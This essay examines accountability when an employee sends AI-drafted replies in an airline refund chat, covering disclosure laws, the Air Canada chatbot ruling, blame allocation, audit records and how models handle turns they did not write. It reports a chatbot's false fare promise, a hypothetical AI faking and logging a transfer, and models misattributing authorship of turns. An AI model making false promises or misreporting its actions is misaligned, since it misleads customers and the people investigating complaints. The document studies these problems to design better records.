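### The rules applied to the refund chat

The table applies each law to a large airline and a customer whom that law protects. For AB 3030, the example is instead a clinic discussing a test result, with a doctor in Maria's place.

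| Step | European Union | California, AB 1609 | New York City (proposed) | California, AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI answers | Notice needed, and "Assistant" alone is not enough | Notice if the customer would probably be misled | Notice at the start | Disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person |
| 2. Customer asks for a person | Contact must be quick and efficient | The 15 minutes begin | Airline must offer a person | Instructions should already be there |
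| 3. AI announces a transfer | First notice may suffice, with a reminder likely in a complaint | Announcement alone does not meet the duty | Same notice as step 1 | Disclaimer stays visible |
| 4. Maria writes | No AI notice | Connection made, no AI notice | No AI notice | No disclaimer |
| 5. Maria edits an AI draft | Notice unless she properly reviewed it | No rule on drafts | Unclear | None if the doctor read and reviewed it |
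| 6. Maria sends an AI draft | Notice probably needed after only four seconds | No rule on drafts | Unclear | Disclaimer unless the doctor read and reviewed it |
| 7. AI resumes | New notice advisable, and needed if the customer seems confused | Notice if the customer would probably be misled, which is likelier after Maria | Unclear whether the first notice is enough | Disclaimer |

An airline that operates in all three places could label step 6 "Drafted by AI, sent by Maria". It would then meet the disclosure rules for that message without having to prove that Maria reviewed it.

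### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

A reply can be wrong even if the disclosure is perfect. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and didn't get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

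Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the first phrase to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

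Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. For that, the company must have owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and the customer must have reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot. The airline objected that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another.

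He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The damages appear to be $20 too low. The decision lists fares of $794.98 and $845.38 but gives their total as $1,630.36 when it should be $1,640.36, and another sum is $10 out in the airline's favour.)

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no employee took part in the chat, so it doesn't decide who is responsible for a blended message. But its reasoning suggests that the airline can't avoid responsibility by blaming whoever wrote the words. The AI is part of the airline's service, and in most legal systems employers are responsible for mistakes that staff like Maria make at work. But the AI's unsent $420 draft wasn't a promise to the customer, because the customer never saw it.

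An honest AI label could weaken a customer's claim over a wrong answer. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. An airline might argue that a customer who read "AI can make mistakes" should have checked the answer elsewhere. That argument would be much weaker in step 6, where the customer sees only Maria's name.

### Who should answer for step 6?

Suppose the message in step 6 read "Your refund is on its way", but the payment had failed. The customer, counting on the money, bought another ticket and paid a $35 overdraft fee. If the airline was careless, the customer has a good claim against it, but that doesn't settle who deserves the blame or who should ultimately pay.

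#### The sender

Maria could be held responsible because she approved the message. Courts already treat lawyers this way. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held that they must still make sure their filings are accurate. Holding senders responsible also gives them a reason to read messages before approving them.

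But the comparison with Maria is weak. The lawyers had time to look up the cases, and they knew that by signing a court document they vouched for it. Maria may have a queue of customers, no access to payment records, and a button labelled only "Send".

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. In step 6, the most relevant reason for or against sending the message was whether the payment had gone through, and the drafting tool apparently didn't respond to it. Maria could stop the message, but she may not have had meaningful control in this sense.

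#### The organisation

The airline chose the tool, set Maria's workload and decided what she could look up. It also keeps the money it saves when she works faster. These are good reasons to hold it responsible for errors its arrangements made likely.

Existing rules mostly place responsibility on the business rather than the employee. AB 1609 puts its penalties on the business. The European Commission explains that employees who use an AI under their employer's instructions are not separate "deployers", the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally. Maria therefore has no duty of her own as a deployer.

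Holding the organisation responsible also means that nobody has to find a single culprit. A manager may have set the target for replies per hour, a designer may have put the send button beside the draft, and a buyer may have chosen the supplier. Each contributed only slightly to the overdraft fee.

But this could excuse real carelessness. If the airline gave Maria two minutes per draft and access to the payment system, and she clicked without reading because she wanted to leave early, it would be strange to blame only the airline.

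#### The supplier

The company that made the AI can see errors across many clients and is usually the only one that can correct the model. It may also have chosen the design that lets staff send a draft with one click. Some suppliers tell staff to check every suggestion but make the check very easy to skip. The instruction protects the supplier, but it is a poor safeguard if the supplier knows that busy staff ignore it.

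But the supplier may never have seen the airline's payment records or known how fast its staff worked. Whether the airline can recover the $35 from the supplier depends largely on their contract.

The customer's direct claim against a supplier is also limited. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as an overdraft fee. It could matter more to a patient harmed by an AI-drafted reply. The patient would have to show that the software was defective, but the manufacturer's liability to the patient wouldn't be reduced if someone else's mistake, such as a doctor's failure to notice the error, contributed to the harm.

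#### Four versions of the same message

None of the three answers works for every version of step 6. The table assumes that the same false message went out each time.

| What lay behind the message | Who deserves most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The airline expected a reply every few seconds and gave Maria no access to payment records | The airline |
| Maria had two minutes and full access, but didn't look | Maria, with some left for the airline if it knew this was common |
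| Maria checked, but the payment system wrongly showed the refund as sent | Whoever was responsible for the payment system |
| The supplier knew that its tool announced refunds before payment and didn't warn anyone | The supplier |

The customer shouldn't have to find out which version is true before getting the $35 back. It makes sense for the airline to pay first and then settle with its employee or supplier, because it has the records and is the only one with a relationship to everyone involved. Maria should answer only for what she had the time, information and authority to check, not for everything that goes out under her name.

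### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people may blame Maria in all four versions. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

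One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misjudged what was happening in the reactor. Early explanations stressed their errors. Maria could be misled in the same way if the airline's software showed "refund issued" as soon as it sent the instruction to the bank.

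A later criminal case followed a similar pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to stay off while its own software was driving.

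Step 6 could easily produce a moral crumple zone. The customer sees Maria's name and the software records her click, but the target that made her hurry appears in neither place. The airline could fire her, keep the target, and tell the customer it had dealt with the problem.

### When the AI takes the blame

Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found nearly the opposite in an experiment published in 2020. People messaged each other in either an ordinary app or one with "smart replies", short answers suggested by an AI. The researchers arranged for some conversations to go well and others badly. When a conversation went badly, people who had used the smart-reply app held their human partner less responsible and assigned some of the blame to the AI. They treated the AI as having played a part only when things went wrong. Hohenstein and Jung therefore described the AI itself as the moral crumple zone.

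Both findings can be right. Elish studied accidents in which investigators, courts and the press looked for someone to hold accountable, and a machine can't be fired or prosecuted. Hohenstein and Jung asked participants about their partner in a low-stakes chat, and the participants knew that an AI was suggesting replies. The refund customer in step 6 doesn't know that an AI is suggesting replies, so they can't assign it any of the blame.

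Labelling the message "Drafted by AI, sent by Maria" might therefore protect Maria, as disclosure protected ratings of Leon's integrity after he failed. It could also hurt her, because in experiments that Hohenstein, Jung and colleagues published in 2023, people rated a partner more negatively if they suspected the partner of using smart replies. Neither set of experiments involved a customer with money at stake or an employee who had sent a whole AI-written message.

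The label could also make it too easy for the airline to blame the AI. A company that answers every complaint with "the AI made a mistake" is repeating the argument that Air Canada lost before the tribunal. If the airline wants Maria to share responsibility for what she sends, it could start by letting her reject a draft, or spend two minutes checking one, without counting it against her targets.

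## What should the record of a shared conversation contain?

Suppose the refund customer complains a week later that the airline offered too little and that the money never arrived. The airline gives an investigator the ordinary transcript, which includes these lines:

| Time | Name | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 14:04:30 | Maria | Hello, I'm looking at your booking now. |
| 14:06:20 | Maria | We can refund $240 to your card. |
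| 14:08:07 | Maria | Your refund is on its way. |

These are steps 4, 5 and 6, and Maria seems to have written all of them. The investigator can't tell that an AI first put the refund at $420, or that Maria sent the last message four seconds after its draft appeared. The customer may have a screenshot, but it would show the same three lines, so only the airline could have kept the missing details.

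### Entries for steps 5 and 6

A useful oversight record needs an entry for each message. In the invented entries below, the ticket cost $420 and the fare rules deduct $180 when a customer cancels.

| Field | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft as produced | "We can refund $420 to your card." | "Your refund is on its way." |
| Model and version | Support model 4.2 | Support model 4.2 |
| What the AI had to work from | The chat and the booking, but not the fare rules | The chat and the booking, but not the payment system |
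| Draft shown to Maria | 14:05:10 | 14:08:03 |
| What Maria opened | Fare rules, 14:05:32 | Nothing |
| Edits | Maria changed "$420" to "$240" | None |
| Approved and sent by | Maria, 14:06:20 | Maria, 14:08:07 |
| Text sent | "We can refund $240 to your card." | "Your refund is on its way." |
| Label the customer saw | "Maria" | "Maria" |
| Maria's other open chats | 2 | 4 |

The investigator can now see that the AI introduced the wrong sum, probably because it never had the fare rules. Maria opened them and deducted the $180. If she had opened nothing and the ticket had been fully refundable, the same edit would have looked like a typing error.

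In step 6 she opened nothing, so she did not check the payment. She had also taken on two more chats since step 5, which matters when the airline decides how much she is to blame.

The airline has to save each draft when the AI produces it. A language model may answer the same question differently the next time, and suppliers retire old versions, so the airline may not be able to recreate the $420 draft later. The version number also lets the airline look for the same mistake in other conversations.

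Handoffs need entries of their own.

| Field | Step 3: AI to Maria | Step 7: Maria to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offered by | AI, 14:02:10 | Maria, 14:09:40 |
| Reason | Customer asked for a person | Only the confirmation was left |
| What the customer saw | "I'm transferring you to a colleague", 14:02:11 | The name changed to "Assistant" |
| Accepted by | Maria, 14:03:25 | AI's program, 14:09:41 |
| Passed on | The AI's summary | The messages as sent, including $240 |

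For 74 seconds in step 3, the AI still had control of the conversation after the customer had been told about a colleague. In a "fake transfer", the record would contain the announcement but no offer or acceptance. The routing software should write these entries, because an AI that announces a transfer it never made could also log that transfer.

### What automated cars record

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the driver or the automated system was in control. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a car with automated lane-keeping to carry a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. The recorder logs the time when the lane-keeping system starts or stops, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre. For some events, it also logs the reason.

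According to Doherty's *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021), the UN group that worked on these recorders wanted the data to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering document on similar recorders, adds that without a human driver the automated system may be "the only witness" to a collision. The data could also help settle liability, but a UN working party agreed that this was not the main purpose, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

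The recorder works with so little data because the United Nations treats an activated lane-keeping system as being in primary control of the car. Knowing whether the system was on is therefore nearly enough to tell who was driving. An airline could keep an equally small log of handoffs for every conversation with little harm to anyone's privacy. But that log would show only that Maria had control throughout steps 4, 5 and 6, which the transcript already suggests. For a blended message, the airline would also need to record the wording.

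More detailed driving records are coming. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on the data that the upcoming UN regulation on automated driving should require for investigating incidents and for monitoring safety in general.

### A common file format

When a conversation moves from one company's software to another's, each system can end up with only part of the record. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is working on a file format called vCon that could hold the whole record. IETF's *vCon Overview* (2026) divides the contents into four parts: the parties, the dialog they exchanged, any analysis of it, and attachments.

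This format suits handoffs well. An earlier version, the IETF's *draft-petrie-vcon*, already has fields for the originator of a piece of dialog, the history of the parties, and transfers between them.

AI drafts are harder to record. IETF's *The vCon* defines the format as a container for information about a "real-time, human conversation", and the unsent $420 draft was never part of the conversation. The airline could store it as an attachment or as analysis, but both categories are general-purpose. Another company's software would not recognise the text as an early version of step 5 unless it was programmed with the airline's own convention. *The JSON vCon* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an extension for contact centres, which would be a sensible place to agree on a shared convention.

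### The police reports that lost their drafts

The most heated dispute over whether to keep AI drafts is about police reports. Axon, an American maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement and files the report, much as Maria edits and sends step 5. Prosecutors may rely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone.

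In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One did not keep a draft after an officer had copied the text and closed the window. The log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the AI. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

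Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. EFF replied that a word-processed report comes from one person, while Draft One adds text from a second party. EFF has the better argument, since an officer who rewrites a sentence can at least be asked what they meant by the first version, whereas asking the AI would not be useful.

Some police departments could not find the reports they had written with Draft One. Lafayette, Indiana, for example, told EFF that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find its reports only because each one included a disclosure, meant for readers, that named the product. It searched for that name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

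Experienced readers also cannot identify AI-assisted police reports by their style. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate but did no better than chance at identifying them.

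### California's compromise

According to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, the governor signed California's SB 524 on 10 October 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and must record who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign that the facts are correct.

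Lawmakers had considered requiring a much fuller record. The March 2025 version, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required keeping every draft and every change. A later text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) required keeping only the first draft, but would still have required identifying anyone who changed the report. The final law dropped that identification requirement, and California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025) confirms that the Assembly narrowed the audit trail.

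The compromise works fairly well for a single editor. Comparing the first draft with the final text shows the net result of the edits, which is all an investigator needs in step 5. It fails when two people edit the same report, because nobody can tell who changed what. A chat system could use the same method without logging Maria's keystrokes, as long as it kept every new draft she asked for and recorded who else edited the message.

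After the law passed, EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change its product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a feature that stores the AI's original text. The feature is off by default and does not save any edited versions.

The record has to include what the AI worked from. When officers type or dictate extra details for the AI to work into the report, Axon logs that they did so but does not store the details. If a false statement appears in the draft but not in the recording, no one can tell from the stored draft whether the AI invented it or the officer supplied it. SB 524 doesn't help, because it requires a record of the footage but not of the officer's notes. The same problem would arise if Maria typed "offer a full refund" into the drafting tool and the airline kept only the resulting $420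 draft.

California's rules don't apply in other states. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (2026) found that no Wyoming law specifically required an original AI report to be kept after an officer edited it. Three police departments in the state were testing AI for reports and evidence at the time.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU delayed this duty in an amendment that, according to the National Law Review, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for many systems. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives the new dates.

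| High-risk system | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

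Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule). Organisations that use the systems have a similar six-month minimum, as appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains.

None of this would normally cover the refund chat, although a chat in which an AI assesses someone's loan application would probably be high-risk. Even then, the act doesn't specifically require the record to include drafts or edits. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs from these systems must identify the people who verified the results, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*.

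An airline may still need good records because of the act's disclosure rules. If it leaves the AI label off the message in step 5 on the grounds that Maria properly reviewed it, a regulator could ask how the airline knows she did.

### Customers' privacy

A fuller record contains more information about the customer, some of which may be false. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes testimony about an HIV-positive patient who had mentioned pine needles in the yard, and whom an AI then described as an intravenous drug user. A doctor who deletes that sentence corrects the reply, but a stored draft would still contain the false claim.

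The organisation should therefore mark drafts as unsent and unverified, keep them apart from the customer's ordinary file, and limit who can open them. Axon marks its stored drafts as AI-generated and logs each download. A vCon file could help limit access, because IETF's *Virtualized Conversations (vcon)* describes planned encryption that lets different parties see different parts of a record. The airline can also store references to the booking and the version of the fare rules instead of copying both into every entry, but only if it keeps old versions of the rules.

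Keeping records only briefly is the most effective protection, since nobody can leak or misuse deleted records. Six months would be a reasonable starting point for refunds, but a complaint has to suspend deletion. Jake Moffatt applied to Air Canada for a refund within a week of buying the tickets in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in 2024. If the airline had deleted its records after six months despite his complaint, they would have been gone before the ruling.

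Deletion can also remove too much. In one Axon system, if a department redacts part of a report's narrative under a partial seal, the software deletes the whole original AI draft. Anyone who still needs the rest of the draft must save a copy beforehand.

Sampling could reduce the amount of data further. The airline might keep the draft and the sent text for every message, but keep everything the AI read for only one message in fifty. That would be enough to estimate how often the AI works without the fare rules. It wouldn't help a customer whose message fell outside the sample, so the airline should also keep the full entry for any message that promises money.

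### Watching the operators

The same record would let the airline rank its staff by how many seconds they spend on each draft. The airline could discipline Maria for step 6 and ignore the target that made her hurry. Operators who know they are judged on every pause may also open the fare rules only so that the record shows they did, which would make the record less informative and their work more unpleasant.

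Recording Maria's workload gives her some protection, because the entry then describes the airline's choices as well as hers. The airline could also let her read her own entries, and read them itself only after a complaint or in a random audit. But an employer that owns the software can abandon such limits whenever it likes, so staff would need them written into a contract or into law.

### Drafts as evidence

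Companies also worry that a stored draft will be used against them, which is what Axon's manager meant by "disclosure headaches". The refund customer could argue that the airline owed $420 because its own system had produced that figure. Police groups raised a related objection to SB 524. The Peace Officers Research Association of California feared that defence lawyers would use the AI notice to cast doubt on an officer's account, even if the officer had edited it carefully.

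SB 524 partly addresses this by providing that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. Similarly, an airline can answer that it never offered the $420, and the record would help it explain why. Without the record, the airline would depend on Maria remembering one chat among thousands.

Deleting drafts benefits a company whose AI makes many mistakes and whose staff rarely catch them, but that company's customers are the ones who most need the record. This is a strong reason to require companies by law to keep drafts rather than let each company decide, at least for medical advice, police reports and other messages that can do serious harm.

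### What it costs

Storing text is cheap. Suppose an airline sends a million messages a day and each entry is 3 kilobytes. A year of entries comes to about 1.1 terabytes, and at an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing them costs about $27 a month. If the airline also copied everything the AI read, at 80 kilobytes per message, that would add about 29 terabytes over the year and $730 to the monthly cost.

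Staff time is likely to cost far more. The Peace Officers Research Association listed labour and training alongside storage among its objections, and staff must also answer requests for records and remove data the organisation shouldn't keep. The public defenders who sponsored SB 524 replied that changing Draft One's settings would be enough to meet the bill's requirements. EFF's findings contradict them on the drafts, but Axon's later feature suggests the technical obstacle was small.

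### A click is not attention

These records can show what Maria did but not what she was thinking about, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Axon's safeguards, for example, require an officer to type their name under a statement that they have "reviewed the report in detail", but the guide also lets officers copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before they have to sign anything.

A department can require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. It can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. An officer could spot these sentences by skimming and still miss a much more dangerous error. SmarterArticles gives the example of a report that says a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached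 toward it.

For the same reason, the entries for steps 5 and 6 list actions and have no "reviewed" field. In step 5 Maria opened the fare rules and got the right sum, so she very probably checked it, but the record can't show whether she read the rest of the message.

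## What does the AI know about the turns it did not write?

An investigator can learn from a complete record that Maria sent three of the messages in the refund chat, but the AI that resumes in step 7 won't know this unless the airline's software supplies that information. A chat model generally keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so the software sends it the whole exchange again each time it answers.

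### How a model receives a conversation

The conversation arrives as a list of messages. Each has text and a role, usually "system" for the company's standing instructions, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the model. Software joins the list into one long text, with markers that open and close each turn. The last marker opens a new assistant turn, and the model writes what comes next.

None of these roles fits an employee. If the airline stores everything from its own side of the chat under "assistant", the model receives this list before step 7:

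| Step | Role | Text | Who really sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant | The first answer | AI |
| 2 | user | The request for a person | Customer |
| 3 | assistant | "I'm transferring you to a colleague" | AI |
| 4 | assistant | "Hello, I'm looking at your booking now." | Maria |
| 5 | assistant | "We can refund $240 to your card." | Maria |
| 6 | assistant | "Your refund is on its way." | Maria |

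The model doesn't receive the last column. The chat window displayed Maria's name, but she never typed it, so the model doesn't receive that either. A capable model might infer from step 3 that a colleague took over, but nothing marks where the colleague's turns begin or end.

### Maria's words as the AI's own

Suppose Maria had also waived a $30 fee, which her manager lets her do. The model would see an earlier assistant message granting a waiver and might offer another for the customer's next booking, even though the airline never allows the AI to waive fees.

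Models tend to build on whatever text appears under their role. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. In one test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. The researchers attribute the changes in accuracy largely to the second model sometimes treating earlier answers as settled instead of going back to the passage. In another test, which added new instructions at each turn, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. Only about a quarter of the pairings showed a clear effect, and many of those effects were improvements.

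The role also affects whether a model corrects a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured the "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer despite 80 percent of the user's errors would do so for only about 28 percent of the same errors in its own reply. So if Maria had mistyped the $240, the AI might confirm a figure it would have questioned if the customer had typed it.

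The comparison isn't exact, because Tsui's models were continuing an unfinished reply, whereas Maria's message is complete. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of role from that of position. The models also had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

Style carries over too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe "context pollution", in which errors, invented facts and habits of style spread from earlier replies to later ones. In one real chat, a user asked for code using one method and later another, and the model copied a setting from the old code that caused a bug in the new code. In the refund chat, the AI might harmlessly copy Maria's abbreviations, but it might also copy "I've just checked with my manager", which would be untrue coming from the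 AI.

The model may also deny that a person took part. If the customer asks, "Was that a real person who offered me $240?", a model trained to be honest about being an AI may answer, "No, I'm an AI." The model is an AI, but Maria made the offer in step 5. The mistake comes from missing information about Maria, so training the model to be more honest about itself wouldn't fix it.

### Do models recognise words put in their mouths?

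A model might still notice that some messages attributed to it don't look like its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence. He replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said the word was an accident.

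Lindsey then added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" before the false answer. The models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Their answers therefore depended partly on traces of what they had been about to say. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 detected and named an artificially added concept only about 20 percent of the time, and Lindsey calls the whole capacity "highly unreliable".

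A random word is easier for a model to disown than a sensible sentence from a colleague. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the harder case in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbusters, kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked whether any of the text had come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on their type, and raised no false alarms. It had the lowest detection rate for complete earlier turns, the type most like Maria's messages.

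With stronger prompting, the same model detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning, but warning models in advance also produced false alarms. In a related test, models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced a turn.

A model can also depart from an earlier turn without saying that it noticed anything. In 28 percent of the cases with a false earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still claimed the turn as its own. With refunds, the AI could similarly go back to $420 after Maria had offered $240, though a preference in video games is weak evidence of how a model would treat a sum in a booking system.

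*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a trace of such recognition inside models. Each of five models was more certain of the next word when reading its own text than when reading another model's, and the effect was strongest under the assistant role. Llama-3.1-70B could also report some insertions when asked, but it did so through a different internal mechanism. The signal that makes a model less certain after Maria's messages is therefore different from the one it uses to report whether it wrote them.

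The cues can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful coding work as its own than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful work. An airline that wants to know who wrote step 5 should check its record rather than ask the model.

### One model continuing another's work

The most detailed evidence on taking over someone else's work comes from coding. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, gave AI agents 500 real software problems and switched models partway through. They used a cheap and a strong model from both the Claude family (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and the GPT-5.6 family (Luna and Sol).

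The switch came at the 5th, 10th, 15th, 25th, 35th, 45th or 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model needed for problems of the same difficulty. The second model always inherited the edited files, along with the full history, a summary by either model, or no history. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost of a run.

| What the second model received | Cheap to strong, Claude | Cheap to strong, GPT | Strong to cheap, Claude | Strong to cheap, GPT |
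|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| No history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| No switch, cheap model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
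| No switch, strong model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

(The figures without a switch differ by direction because the researchers counted only problems on which the first model was still working at the switch.)

A strong model that inherited the full history closed less than half of the gap between the cheap model and itself. For Claude, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again would have been better, as starting again solved 79.2 percent of problems at a cost of $0.90. Later switches closed less of the gap than early ones did. For Claude, late switches closed 39 percent of it and early switches closed 57 percent.

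When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it did worse without the stronger model's history. With Claude, it also cost more because it took more steps. The stronger model's notes seem to have guided the weaker one, although notes from a weaker model hindered a stronger one.

Every sender and receiver in this study was a model, so applying its findings to Maria's turns is an inference. Her messages are short, she may know things from a phone call that aren't in the text, and she has authority that the AI lacks. If the pattern carries over, the airline should keep her turns when she knows more than the AI, and could safely cut the AI's failed attempts before she arrived.

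A smaller test used chats in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time, which is closer to customer service. Switching from a cheap Claude model to a strong one recovered 86 percent of the quality gap, while switching from strong to cheap recovered only 31 percent. The last model affected quality more because it had to answer once all the requirements were known. Handing the chat back to the AI for a simple confirmation is therefore safer than handing it back while the customer may still bring up a second ticket.

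### Four ways to tell the AI about Maria

| Fix | What the model reads about step 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate role | "operator: We can refund $240 to your card." | Most models have no such role |
| Named speaker | The same text under "assistant", with the name "Maria" | Some interfaces have no field for a name |
| Inserted note | "Maria, an employee, sent the last three messages." | The model may give it little weight |
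| Fresh summary | "Maria, an employee, offered $240." | It loses her exact wording |

A separate role would be the cleanest solution, but a model learns its roles in training, so an airline that rents a model can't simply add a role. Storing Maria's messages under "user" would be worse, because her offer would look like a claim by the customer. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, reports that assistants built for one person misidentify speakers and addressees once several people share a conversation.

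The airline can still record the correct speaker in its own files. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated conversations between AI agents, stores who said what without using any model's role labels. It converts the speakers to "self" and "partner" only when preparing the history for a particular model, and it allows several partners. An airline that stored its chats this way could adopt an operator role later without guessing who wrote the old messages.

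A name is easier to add. OpenAI's developer reference lists a name field alongside a message's role and text, and LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes the field as a way to tell apart participants who share a role. But a developer complained in the forum post *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API* that OpenAI's newer interface had dropped it. The airline could instead start Maria's messages with "Maria (employee):", but the model might then copy the label into its replies.

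Ganz and colleagues inserted a note telling the strong Claude model that a different model had done the earlier work, and left the full history in place. The share of problems solved rose slightly, from 69.3 to 70.5 percent, and the cost rose from $1.62 to $1.67. Removing the history worked better (72.1 percent). But they told the model only that the writer had changed. A note for the refund chat could also include the facts that the $240 replaces the AI's draft and that the AI may not waive fees itself.

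The evidence for summaries is better. Huang and colleagues took real conversations and replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary. Four models often answered as well as they did with the full history, or better, and their answers were about a quarter shorter. The earlier replies came from the original chats, so the models were mostly reading text they had not written. However, a judge model rated the answers, and none of the conversations involved money owed to a user.

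Summarizing each reply in one sentence could easily leave out a deadline or condition that Maria had mentioned, so the summary has to state promises and completed actions exactly.

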